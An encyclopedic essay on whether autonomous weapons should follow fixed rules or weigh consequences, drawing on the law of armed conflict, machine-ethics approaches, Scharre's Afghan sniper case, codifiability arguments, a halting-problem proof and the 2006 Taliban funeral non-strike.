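# Fixed rules and judgement of consequences in autonomous weapons

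## Rules, consequences and weapons that choose targets

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense defines it in nearly the same words, and Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view because the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch and many scholars share it. The weapon need not be sophisticated. The definition covers missiles that home on radar signals, batteries that shoot down incoming missiles and even landmines, all of which armies have had for decades. Such a weapon "selects" a target only in the sense that its sensor readings match a description people fixed beforehand, and the match triggers the attack.

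The person who activates such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where (Anews, 2026, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*). Moral restraint therefore depends on how the weapon is designed and what limits its users set. A soldier can hold fire when something unforeseen happens, but an activated weapon will do so only if its makers programmed or trained a restraint into it, or if its users limited the places, hours and targets open to it. That restraint might consist of fixed rules, meaning instructions that apply whenever conditions people set in advance are met, whatever the outcome, or of some capacity to weigh the consequences of an attack.

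### Weapons that attack and systems that recommend

Autonomy often depends more on the mode in which a weapon is used than on the weapon itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, give the example of Brimstone, a British missile that aircraft fire at ground targets. In one mode, a person marks the target vehicle with a laser. In the other, the crew loads data about the target and the search area, and the missile finds and hits armoured vehicles there with no further input. Crews choose the mode partly based on whether civilians or friendly troops are nearby. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, also has a supervised mode, in which it fires only on a person's command, and an unsupervised one.

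The ICRC lists decision-support systems separately from autonomous weapons. These systems suggest a target, such as a building, a vehicle or a named person, and a human decides whether to attack. The distinction depends on how much the human actually decides. Israel's Iron Dome calculates whether an incoming rocket threatens a protected area and, if so, launches an interceptor. Operators have only a fraction of a second to veto the launch, so Amoroso and Tamburrini count the system as autonomous in practice. If a person approved a computer's list of targets at a similar pace, it would be just as doubtful that the person was making the decision.

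A weapon can be autonomous even if humans are involved before its launch. In December 2025 the UN's group of governmental experts on these weapons recorded, in a draft since superseded, that a weapon still counts as autonomous when an operator sets the parameters of its targets (GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025)). *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on the subject, also classifies a sentry gun as autonomous even if a commander can turn it off at will, because the gun both selects and engages targets while it is on.

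According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armies have so far mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and often under supervision. A crude restraint may be enough there. The ICRC also warns that the limits on where these weapons are used and what they target are loosening, and the moral questions become much harder when people are present.

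### One strike and three verdicts

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of acts depends, directly or through rules, on the value of outcomes. Its two main forms, act and rule consequentialism, disagree with each other almost as sharply as they do with rival theories. A hypothetical case illustrates the disagreement.

A rocket crew is about to fire on a town. An officer has one armed drone and three options. She can hit the launcher, which stands in a lane beside a working clinic, and she expects the blast to kill the crew of three and five patients. She can hit the house of the crew commander's parents a few streets away, which would kill both parents. She has good reason to think the crew would then abandon the launcher and run to the house. Or she can hold fire and sound the sirens, and she expects the rockets to kill twelve townspeople.

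Act consequentialism is the view that each act should be judged by its own outcome. On the figures given, this means the officer should hit the house, because two deaths are fewer than eight or twelve. An act consequentialist who is reluctant to accept this can also count later effects, such as reprisals or the lesson other armies would draw. If hitting the house still has the better outcome, the strike is right on this view.

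A deontological constraint is a prohibition that holds even when breaking it would produce a better outcome. The most familiar one in war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. It rules out attacking the house, because the parents' deaths would be the means of stopping the rockets. The patients' deaths would be a foreseen side effect of attacking the launcher, which is a military target. Many deontologists accept such deaths if the harm is not out of proportion to the good, so an officer who reasons this way would attack the launcher.

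Rule consequentialism is the view that acts should follow the rules whose general adoption has the best outcome. Suppose that officers under pressure tend to overrate threats and undercount patients, so that a flat ban on strikes beside working clinics would save more lives over hundreds of cases than leaving the matter to each officer. Then she should hold fire, even though twelve people will probably die. This verdict hangs on facts that could turn out otherwise. Rocket crews who learn of the ban may start parking beside clinics, and if enough of them do, the best rule will permit some of the strikes. (Armies that keep to a costly rule commonly defend it in just this way, by its results over many cases.)

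Amoroso and Tamburrini sort arguments about whether to ban autonomous weapons into deontological reasons, which concern the duties of commanders and the rights of the people attacked, and consequentialist reasons, which concern peace and stability. They concede that it is hard to make a sound consequentialist case against every lethal autonomous weapon, since some pose no great threat to overall welfare. They respond by putting duties and rights first wherever they apply and letting consequences decide the rest. They would therefore prohibit autonomy in lethal weapons but allow it in some defensive systems that hit only objects. A programmer could give a machine the same ordering by having it rule out a list of forbidden acts and then compare the outcomes of the remaining ones.

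### What makes an act right, and how to choose one

A criterion of rightness (what makes an act right) is different from a decision procedure (how an agent should go about choosing). A consequentialist therefore need not want a machine that calculates, nor a deontologist one that obeys rules. The philosopher R. Eugene Bales used this distinction in 1971 to defend act utilitarianism, the best-known form of act consequentialism. It matters much more for machines than it did for his human readers, because an engineer can choose a machine's decision procedure.

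Estimating deaths takes time and good information, and both are usually scarce during an attack. If a weapon that never fires beside a clinic leads to fewer deaths over its service life than one that estimates the harm each time, an act consequentialist should prefer the weapon with the rule. She can agree entirely with a rule consequentialist about what to build, even though she will think the weapon acts wrongly on some days when the rule consequentialist thinks it acts rightly.

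A deontologist may also need a machine that predicts consequences. A system cannot apply a rule against killing civilians out of proportion to the good achieved unless it can estimate how many civilians a blast will reach. Even a plain ban on attacking civilians involves probability, because sensors rarely establish for certain who someone is. Somebody has to decide how certain the system must be before it attacks, and it is hard to see how to do that without considering the consequences of each kind of mistake.

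### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law on attacks already combines fixed rules with judgement of consequences. Its main text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. Most states have joined it. The United States and Israel are not parties, but both accept many of its rules on attack as customary law.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Article 48 states the basic duty. Article 51 forbids making civilians the object of attack and removes that protection only for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. Article 52 defines military objectives as objects that make an effective contribution to military action through their nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances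 of the moment. Because those circumstances change, an object can become or stop being a lawful target while looking the same. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that is a lawful target while it carries soldiers but not after it goes back to carrying passengers.

Proportionality, also in Article 51, is the ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". It resembles consequentialism but differs in what it tests and requires. The test is what a commander could expect beforehand, not what happened. The rule forbids excessive harm but does not require the best available result. It also compares civilian lives with military advantage, and the two have no common unit, so no simple ratio of deaths answers the question. Proportionality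 applies only once an attack has passed the test of distinction. In the officer's case, the strike on the parents' house is unlawful however many townspeople it would save, while the lawfulness of the strike on the launcher depends on whether five dead patients would be excessive.

Article 57 adds precautions in attack. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and give effective warning where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. The duty to cancel is hard to apply to an autonomous weapon, because after activation there may be nobody able to notice either problem.

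### Rules and standards

"Excessive" and "feasible" are standards, which people must interpret in each case. The protection of hospitals is much closer to a fixed rule. Articles 12 and 13 of the same treaty require forces to respect and protect medical units at all times. A hospital loses this protection only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, for acts harmful to the enemy, and only after a warning has gone unheeded. Applying the exception takes some judgement, but ordinarily a soldier needs to know only that the building is a hospital.

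The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer analysed a characteristic defect of rules in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule picks out a feature that usually accompanies the harm it is meant to prevent, but not always, so it forbids some harmless acts and permits some harmful ones. Suppose a weapon is instructed never to fire within 300 metres of a marked hospital. The instruction is over-inclusive because it blocks a shot at a lone tank on a road 250 metres from an evacuated hospital, and under-inclusive because it does not protect the wounded in an unmarked school basement. Widening the radius protects more patients but also blocks more harmless shots, so no radius removes both errors.

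A standard avoids these errors in principle, because the person applying it can take the evacuation and the basement into account. But two careful officers may disagree about what is excessive, neither can say in advance exactly what the other would do, and a tired or frightened officer may judge badly. A standard leaves the judgement to whoever is on the scene, while a rule leaves it to drafters in an office who have time to think.

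The ICRC's working paper shows how states might deliberately replace a standard with a rule. It proposes that they restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, and forbid their use against people altogether. This would exclude some lawful targets, including the bus while it has soldiers in it. But a weapon restricted to tanks is far less likely to strike something that has become civilian since the launch. The restriction would not be sufficient, and the ICRC does not present it as such, because a tank beside a block of flats is still military by nature, and whether hitting it is proportionate is still a matter of judgement.

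Armed forces make similar trade-offs in their rules of engagement, which are their own orders on when and how they may use force and are often stricter than the law. How far this process can go depends on whether a finite set of rules, which people or machines could apply without further judgement, can capture moral judgement. This is called the problem of codifiability. One well-known objection to autonomous weapons is that no such set of rules can do this.

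### Written in, learned or combined

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in *Moral Machines* (2009), divided the ways of giving a machine moral restraint into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. The division is still used, but it concerns where the restraint comes from and does not correspond to the two sides of the debate over rules and consequences.

In a top-down design, people write the principles into the machine. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) surveyed the methods then in use. The simplest is a rule-based governor, a module that approves or blocks each plan before the machine acts on it. Other designs list forbidden states of the world and check whether a proposed action would lead to one. The principles can also concern consequences. Wallach and Allen counted utilitarianism as a top-down theory because a programmer can also write down "minimise expected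 deaths". A project called HERA expressed several moral theories as logical formulae and tested actions against a diagram of causes and effects. A person had to draw the diagram beforehand, and the machine could not revise it when new information arrived.

Top-down designs require their designers to anticipate every situation. Nallur reports that such systems cope badly with unforeseen circumstances, and that even simple contradictions between rules and situations made it hard to guarantee how the early logic-based governors would behave. He also wrote that no known governor could carry out the inference needed to tell whether a response is proportional. He was writing in 2020, before large language models became widespread, and this claim covers only systems that existed then, so it does not show that the task is impossible.

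In a bottom-up design, the machine learns restraint from examples or from trial and error. With reinforcement learning, for instance, it tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually settles on behaviour that brings more reward. Nobody has to list the rules, but someone has to choose the reward, which is an ethical decision. The machine can also learn only from what its sensors pick up, so training can't teach it to tell a shepherd from a scout if nothing in the sensor data distinguishes them.

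Hybrid designs combine the two. Nallur describes a medical program from 2006 that started with established principles of biomedical ethics and derived more general rules from training cases. It then advised a nurse, for example, on whether to try again with a patient who had refused an antibiotic. In a weapon, the most likely combination is a trained classifier that labels objects in camera images and written rules that determine what the weapon may do in response to each label.

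### What predictability means for each

Predictability is how well people can foresee what a system will do, and with what effects, in the conditions where it is used. Participants in the UN talks have disagreed about whether the law should expressly require it. A system's actions can be predictable even when their effects are not. A landmine, for example, follows the simple rule of exploding under enough pressure, but nobody can foresee who will step on it.

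Written rules therefore give limited predictability. Engineers can read them and sometimes prove things about them. Nallur cites 2016 work that used model checking, an exhaustive mathematical search through the possible states of a system, to verify that an autonomous aircraft would pick the plan with the fewest ethical violations. The proof is about a model, so it applies to the world only as far as the model includes what the aircraft will meet.

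Learned behaviour usually has no rule that people can read, so confidence in it has to come from testing, and that confidence weakens as conditions move further from those of the tests. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for prohibitions, argues that realistic simulations can indicate only how simpler, deterministic systems will behave. This claim is probably too strong for a system whose training stopped before deployment, because testers can at least run the same software that soldiers will use. It is much more convincing for a weapon that keeps learning in the field. Lundgren and Wood, who take no side on whether states should permit autonomous weapons generally, think that such a weapon almost certainly could not pass the testing and validation it needs, and that using it would likely be illegal.

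A weapon that weighs consequences is also harder to predict, whether its method is written in or learned. Suppose that the officer's drone is autonomous, that its software rules out attacks on civilians, and that it picks the remaining option with the fewest expected deaths. With five patients in the clinic, it hits the launcher, because it expects eight deaths if it strikes and twelve if it doesn't. With ten patients, it expects thirteen deaths if it strikes, so it holds fire. Nobody can tell which it will do without knowing its estimate of the number of patients, and that estimate may be poor. A drone with a flat rule against firing beside clinics holds fire in both cases, and its operators know this before it takes off, provided that the clinic is on its map. If the clinic is missing from the map, this drone fires however many patients are inside.

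## The girl with the goats: a lawful shot that soldiers would not take

In the officer's case, the law forbids the strike that would save the most lives, but it can also permit an attack that nearly everyone would think wrong. Paul Scharre served as a US Army Ranger and later led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In the introduction to *Army of None* (2018), he describes such an incident from his time in Afghanistan.

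In the spring of 2004, his sniper team climbed through the night to a mountaintop near the border with Pakistan to watch for Taliban fighters crossing. There was little cover, and at daybreak a farmer saw their heads above the rocks. Soon a girl of "maybe five or six" came up from the village with two goats. She walked a long, slow loop around the team and kept glancing at them, and it was fairly clear that she had come to look them over. They heard chirping, which they took to be the girl whistling to her goats, but later realised was a radio. After she left, Taliban fighters came up the mountainside, and the team spotted them first and opened fire. The noise brought out the whole village, and the team had to call for extraction.

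Back in their safe house, the soldiers discussed what they would do differently. In a talk in 2018, Scharre said that they had considered seizing any civilian who came up the mountain and searching them for a radio. Nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre believes that killing her would have been wrong but legal, because the law of war sets no minimum age for a target and she was helping the enemy. He writes that a machine programmed to kill lawful enemy combatants would have attacked her.

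### Whether the shot was lawful

The girl was a civilian, so Scharre is not quite right to call her a combatant. She could at most have lost her protection from attack while she was taking a direct part in hostilities. An enemy may shoot a sleeping soldier, but not a village lookout who has handed back her radio and gone home.

The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three tests for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm one side, it must cause that harm directly, and it must be meant to help the other side. Reporting a sniper team's position to men who are about to attack it probably meets all three, although a five-year-old may have little idea what her reports are for. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the ICRC's approach with the Pentagon's, which is looser. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual lists considerations to weigh and gives acting as a lookout as an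 example of direct participation.

Neither approach exempts children, as René Provost, a law professor at McGill University, points out in an article republished by the Royal Society of Canada. The US manual states that a civilian's age does not affect whether he or she is taking a direct part in hostilities, and the ICRC's guidance accepts that children too young to be lawfully recruited may lose their protection. Scharre is therefore right on the central legal point.

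Scharre's claim that the shot would have been lawful is weaker on the evidence. At the time, the team saw a small child with goats walk round their position and stare at them, which a merely curious child might also do. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and the ICRC applies the same presumption to doubts about whether a civilian is taking part. In its 2015 manual, the Pentagon denied that customary law contained any such presumption, but since 2023 it has told commanders there to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Given what the team knew that morning, a shot might well have been unlawful. Scharre's claim would be much stronger if the team had recognised the radio by then.

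Provost does not discuss Scharre's case, but his reading of the law would make the shot harder to justify. He argues that a person's youth should itself raise a doubt, so attackers would need clearer facts to overcome it than they would for an adult. Even then, they should use the least harmful means that would bring the same military advantage. He accepts that soldiers may shoot a child who is running at them and firing a rifle. But if a drone finds a uniformed child fighter asleep against a tree, he would require the attacker to show that killing the child would bring a clear advantage and that no less harmful alternative exists. Scharre's team could have seized and searched the girl instead of shooting her.

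Much of this is a proposal about how to read the law, and lawyers dispute whether attackers ever have a duty to capture rather than kill. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, holds that nothing in treaty or customary law requires a soldier to spare a combatant he may lawfully target, and that doing so is an ethical choice. Participants at a conference on child soldiers gave an answer close to Scharre's, that targeting such children is legal but immoral except in actual combat or perhaps self-defence. *Targeting child soldiers* responds to their answer and objects to separating law from morality so sharply.

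Court rulings on child recruitment don't settle when a child may lawfully be attacked. The ICRC points out that "participation" has a wider meaning in the rules against recruiting children than in the rule that removes protection from attack. A commander who uses a girl as a lookout may therefore commit a crime even if his enemies may not lawfully shoot her. Opinio Juris' *Do Child Soldiers Remain Civilians?* (2016), a guest post on a law blog, reports that a chamber of the International Criminal Court refused to treat membership of an armed group as proof that a child under 15 was taking a direct part in hostilities. Armies have mostly had to improvise. *L'attaque directe d'enfants-soldats en droit international humanitaire* (2018), also by Provost, reports that Canada adopted what is said to be the first official military doctrine on child soldiers only in 2017.

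### One more rule, or a calculation

Scharre's machine shoots the girl because of the instruction he imagines giving it. The law of war permits attacks on certain people but doesn't require an army to attack all of them, so a machine could comply with the law without firing. A programmer could also add a stricter rule, such as one against attacking anyone who looks younger than fifteen unless that person is shooting. This rule would have spared the girl if the software could judge her age.

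It would also have drawbacks. Provost recounts how a squad from the Royal Irish Regiment in Sierra Leone hesitated to fire on the West Side Boys, a group made up mostly of armed children, which then took the soldiers prisoner. British forces rescued them two weeks later in an assault that killed between 25 and 150 of the West Side Boys. The hesitation may have led to more children's deaths than it prevented.

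A machine that weighed consequences might also have spared the girl, but less dependably than the soldiers, who never considered shooting her. Her report brought fighters up the mountain, and some of them died. Scharre mentions no deaths on his own side. A rifle shot would also have given the team away, so killing her might have gained nothing. But the calculation could favour killing her if the machine had a higher estimate of how many fighters would come, or a lower one of how far the sound of the shot would carry. The machine would also need a value for her life. Provost and Wijenayake argue in *Collateral kids* that incidental harm to a child should weigh more than the same harm to an adult, but a programmer would have to put a number on how much more.

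### The case against codifying moral judgement

One extra rule would have been enough on the mountain. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that no set of rules would be enough in general. The first of their two arguments runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can capture moral judgement in a finite set of rules that an agent could apply without further judgement.
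2. A machine can only follow rules of that kind, because it lacks the other abilities that judgement requires.
3. A machine therefore can't replicate human moral judgement.
4. It is morally problematic to deploy a weapon to make decisions that call for such judgement if it can't replicate it.

The claim about rules goes back to John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). McDowell took from Aristotle the idea that generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. He argued that however carefully someone drafts a moral code, there will be cases in which applying it mechanically seems wrong even to them. A good person knows what to do by seeing which features of a situation matter. McDowell added that a decisive reason may silence competing considerations rather than outweigh them, so that they no longer count as reasons. This describes the snipers' discussion well, since the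 military advantage of shooting the girl played no part in it.

In *Moral Reasons* (1993), Jonathan Dancy tried to explain why codes fail. A fact that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count for nothing in another, or even against it. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him, but not if he stole it from a library. Similarly, a radio carried by a man watching a sniper team is a sign that he is an enemy, but one carried by a five-year-old girl is a sign that an adult has put her in danger.

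Purves and his colleagues can make their argument without accepting all of Dancy's theory, which casts doubt on whether morality needs principles at all. They point out that John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought it impossible to write rules of conduct that need no exceptions. The rule consequentialist Brad Hooker holds that people need sensitivity and imagination to tell whether a rule applies. So a person can believe that the best rules determine what is right and still doubt that anyone could write them out for a machine.

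To support the claim about machines, Purves and his colleagues name several abilities that judgement might require: reflective equilibrium (adjusting general principles and intuitions about particular cases until they fit together), perceiving facts as moral considerations, moral imagination and moral experience. They hold that robots cannot have any of these, even in principle.

Their other argument grants that a machine might behave exactly as a good soldier would. They describe a racist who joins an army fighting a just war, obeys the rules on distinction and proportionality, and kills only lawful targets, but kills them because he hates their ethnicity. They also describe a sociopath whom moral reasons do not move. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, even if he killed nobody he should have spared. Purves and his colleagues conclude that acting for the right reasons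 matters in itself. Because a machine can't take anything as a reason, its attacks would lack something even if every one were correct. They regard this as a serious reason against autonomous weapons, but accept that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it.

### Three difficulties in following the law

A weapon might not need moral judgement if it could follow the law. Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, doubts that following the law would be much easier than making moral judgements. In *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024), he identifies three difficulties, which he calls heterogeneity, semantic variation and global reasoning.

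Heterogeneity means that laws contain rules of very different kinds. Laws fall anywhere between computer instructions, which name one condition and one action, and moral rules such as "treat people with respect", which apply in countless situations. Some laws require an act, while others forbid or merely permit it. People usually grasp these differences without effort, but a programmer has to represent them explicitly. Scharre's hypothetical machine goes wrong because its programmer has turned a permission to attack into an order.

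Semantic variation concerns the vague words in standards. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, for example, requires forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, and what counts as reasonable may vary between communities. Schieman has the same difficulty when he tells his son not to hit people. He means to allow self-defence, but the exception he states, "unless it is strictly necessary", is just as vague.

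Global reasoning is the task of fitting rules together. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination, though nobody could work that out from the sentence alone. Rules can also conflict. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked civilian vehicles that seemed to be collecting the wounded, partly because insurgents used such vehicles to recover weapons. The wording of the Conventions does not protect these vehicles, but the purpose of the rule, to help the wounded, seems to apply to them, so the soldier has to decide from context.

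Schieman regards it as an empirical question whether machines could overcome these difficulties. They matter less for a torpedo that attacks submarines in a closed area of sea, which has to apply very little of the law, than for a drone searching a village for fighters, which has to apply nearly all of it.

### A choice that no algorithm can always get right

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) present what looks like a proof from computer science that machines must sometimes fail. They use variants of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from one group of people towards another. In the early variants, the agent must choose between two evils, cannot know what another person will freely decide, or lacks some crucial fact, such as that a switch has rusted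 in place. People would do no better than machines in these cases. The final variant has one right choice, full information and no element of chance, but no algorithm can always find that choice.

In this variant, an engineer under suspicion delivers the software for a railway switch along with its source code. A robot must keep her in custody if the software would ever send a trolley into a group of workers, and release her otherwise. The robot therefore has to work out whether a particular instruction in a program will ever run.

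The proof that this is impossible in general relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. No algorithm can do this for every program. To see why, suppose one could. A programmer could then use it to write a contrary program, which takes the code of any program as input and checks whether that program would stop when run on its own code. If it would, the contrary program loops forever; otherwise it stops. Run on its own code, the contrary program stops if and only if it does not stop, which is a contradiction.

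Englert and colleagues then link the railway switch to the halting problem. For any program *B* and input *y*, one can write a switch controller that receives a signal *n* characters long and simulates the first *n* steps of *B* running on *y*. If *B* stops within those steps, the controller sends the trolley into the workers, and otherwise it leaves them alone. The controller always finishes in time roughly proportional to *n*, and some signal will send the trolley into the workers if and only if *B* eventually stops on *y*. A robot that could always tell whether such a controller was safe could also solve the halting problem, so no such robot can exist. In a military version, drones land on suspicious vehicles, inspect the code of their autopilots, and must use deadly force if and only if the code is malicious.

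The proof is sound, but it shows only that any one algorithm will fail on some of the infinitely many possible programs. An algorithm could still give the right answer for every program an engineer will ever write. Englert and colleagues concede that the failures might be rare and artificial. They add that it is hard to say what a "typical" program is, because the proportion of hard cases depends on how one encodes programs.

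A designer can also choose which kind of error the machine risks making. Suppose a drone attacks a vehicle only after finding an input that makes the vehicle's autopilot cause a crash. The halting problem will then never lead the drone to destroy a harmless vehicle, but the drone may still be searching when a dangerous one reaches its target. Authorities could avoid much of the problem by requiring manufacturers to supply a computer-checkable proof that their software is safe, as Englert and colleagues recommend.

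We also learn little about moral judgement from their example, since they stipulate which choice is right and the robot fails only because it cannot predict what a program will do. They don't say whether a human guard would do better.

### Error rates and learned judgement

Heller, like the roboticist Ronald Arkin before him, replies to critics of autonomous weapons that human soldiers also fail. He cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and compassion does not prevent such mistakes. He also doubts that mercy towards enemies is always good. He retells a story from the Second World War in which British soldiers at Anzio saw a German enjoying the spring weather and scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant objected that the man's friends would now learn where the trenches were, much as the girl's report gave away the soldiers'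 position.

According to this reply, armies might still be right to replace soldiers with machines even if moral judgement resists codification, because the judgement that soldiers actually exercise may be worse than a crude rule. The reply is strong where the danger is misidentification, but the girl was in danger because she could be identified correctly. A machine with better hearing would have recognised the radio, removing the doubt that may have protected her in law. Purves and his colleagues expect machines to make fewer factual mistakes than people. Unless such a machine has some further restraint, its accuracy will make it more likely to kill a child in her position.

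A consequentialist can generalise Heller's point by saying that only the rate of wrongful killing matters, whatever anyone's reasons for acting. This is an objection to the claim that right reasons matter in themselves. It defeats an absolute ban based on that claim, but Purves and his colleagues don't defend such a ban. Someone who values good motives for their own sake can still say that something is lost without them, but few people would accept many extra deaths to preserve them.

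Any comparison of how often soldiers and machines kill wrongfully depends on which killings count as wrongful. Suppose that in a thousand patrols soldiers kill 40 civilians by mistake, while machines kill 10 by mistake and also kill 15 child lookouts whom soldiers would have spared. The machines kill fewer people in total, 25 against 40. Counting only unlawful killings makes it 10 against 40 and leaves out the children. People have to decide whether the children's deaths count before they can compare the rates, and on Scharre's reading the law does not settle that.

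Heller also answers the objection about right reasons more directly. He argues that an autonomous weapon only carries out targeting rules that people have chosen, so the reasons that matter are theirs. This is convincing for his example of the Mark 46 torpedo, which seeks out any submarine within range, but less so for a weapon that meets situations its makers never thought about. If neither the programmer nor the commander had considered child lookouts, the weapon could kill one without anyone having judged that the killing was justified.

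Machine learning is a more serious problem for the codifiability argument, because it undermines the claim that a machine can only follow rules of the kind that McDowell and Dancy criticised. They gave reasons to doubt that moral judgement reduces to principles that people could state. A trained neural network is a finite program that a computer runs without further judgement, but its numerical weights are not principles that anyone could state, so machines are not confined to rules in that sense. One could count any program as a set of rules, but the claim that rules cannot capture moral judgement would then be far stronger, and examples like the borrowed book do not establish it. Purves and his colleagues could still insist that judgement requires moral perception or experience and that no program has either, but they would need to defend that separately.

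So the argument does not rule out a machine that replicates moral judgement, though it hardly follows that any existing machine does. Schieman has some sympathy for the idea that compliance is enough, however a machine achieves it. But he worries that a network trained on examples of lawful conduct would learn only something close to the ban on targeting civilians, perhaps one that holds other things being equal, and that nobody could inspect the network to see what it had learned. He also argued that such systems cope well with cases similar to their training data and poorly with new ones. He wrote this no later than early 2024, and researchers have since tested newer language models on the law of war. A network that had learned from soldiers' choices might well have held its fire on the mountain, but its operators could be confident of this only if someone had thought beforehand to test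 it on something like a small child with a radio.

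## The funeral the US military did not strike

None of Scharre's snipers considered shooting the girl, so they needed no rule to stop them. Two years later, other American soldiers in Afghanistan badly wanted to attack a large group of men they took to be Taliban fighters, but held fire because, according to NBC News, a rule prohibited the attack.

### What the drone filmed and what officials said

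In July 2006 a Predator, a drone that can carry missiles, filmed the men standing in rows in southern Afghanistan. The public heard about it in September, when NBC correspondent Kerry Sanders published a still from the footage on his blog. NBC counted about 190 men, while press accounts of the military's statement put the number at about 100 or somewhat more. An army officer, whom NBC did not name, said he and his colleagues had been excited by the picture and then frustrated to learn that the rules of engagement barred attacks on cemeteries.

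The military at first called the photograph an unauthorised release. It later said it had given a journalist the picture to show that the Taliban were gathering in larger groups, as CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban* reported. An Agence France-Presse report published alongside Motlagh's *Growing Taliban Insurgency Stalks NATO* (2006) quoted the military's statement at greater length. In it, the military said coalition forces had credible intelligence that the men were insurgents and had considered attacking "this tactically viable enemy target". After watching for some time, the forces concluded that the men were in a cemetery, probably burying insurgents the coalition had killed nearby earlier that day, and decided not to strike the group "at that specific location and time".

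The statement gave no reason for not striking. It said that coalition forces do not discuss their rules of engagement but hold themselves to a higher moral standard than their enemies. For contrast, it mentioned a Taliban suicide bomber who had just killed six people at a funeral. That funeral was for Mohammad Hakim Taniwal, the governor of Paktia province, according to the US military report *Taliban Extremist Targets Funeral; Afghan, Coalition Forces Capture Terrorists* (2006).

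The claim that a fixed rule decided the matter comes from NBC and its unnamed officer. A commander may instead have judged this one case, which would fit the words "at that specific location and time". Defense officials had also said repeatedly that they could not promise to avoid religious and cultural sites, because militants often took cover in them. That is hard to reconcile with a ban that had no exceptions. But the officer was involved in the mission and the military did not deny his account, so NBC is probably right at least about what the men watching the screen were told.

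By holding fire, the military lost its chance to strike. *Hold fire at Taliban fighters* (Sherwell, 2006) reported that the fighters left in groups too small for the drone to target, and that the officers were convinced prominent Taliban leaders had been among them. Relatives of American soldiers killed in Afghanistan criticised the decision. Others recalled a night in late 2001 when a Predator tracked the Taliban leader Mullah Omar to a building with 100 fighters inside and nobody ordered a strike. *Liberals Still Obsessed with Rush, Path to 9/11* (The Rush Limbaugh Show, 2006) quoted a newspaper report that intelligence officers were "still fuming". *A Foreign Policy of Nihilism* (The Objective Standard, 2006) expressed uncertainty about whether the story was true, but said that if it was, American foreign policy was altruistic and partly nihilistic.

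### Whose deaths count

The critics assumed that a strike would have saved lives, and it might have. But an impartial consequentialist also counts the fighters' deaths, so killing 190 of them would have to prevent more than 190 other deaths. Motlagh reported that the fighting in the south and east had killed more than 100 American and NATO soldiers in nine months. Saving soldiers from these particular men would hardly have been enough, although the result could have been different if Afghan victims were included or if killing several leaders had shortened the war. A commander who gives no weight to enemy fighters' lives would quickly decide in favor of the strike. The law's proportionality test doesn't count those lives either.

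The law gives fighters no protection for burying their dead, but it does protect civilians who come to mourn. Opinio Juris' *Chesney on Attacking Mourners and Rescuers with Drones (Updated)* (2012) argues that a sniper may lawfully shoot a fighter who is surrounded by civilians, but that a drone strike on a crowded funeral hits the whole group. This objection is very serious if a third of the people in the photograph were civilian brothers and neighbours, but does not apply if everyone was a fighter. The grainy black-and-white picture could not settle which was true. A cemetery is fairly easy to recognise from the air, so the crew could follow a rule about cemeteries without having to determine who was a civilian.

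### Nagel, Brandt and Hare

In 1972, during the Vietnam War, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an exchange between three philosophers about what makes rules of war binding. Thomas Nagel's *War and Massacre* opened the exchange and defended absolutism, his name for a morality that sets limits on what one may do to people, where those limits don't depend on consequences. Nagel accepted that outcomes still count within those limits.

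Nagel derived the limits from the idea that hostility towards a person must respond to something about that person. Someone who thinks a taxi driver has overcharged him may argue about the fare, but may not mock the driver's accent or let down his tyres. In war, a soldier may attack an enemy because he is a threat, but may not attack the enemy's children to break his will, because nothing about the children makes them a fitting object of attack. Nagel gave a similar reason for the immunity of medics, who meet the needs the wounded have as human beings rather than as fighters.

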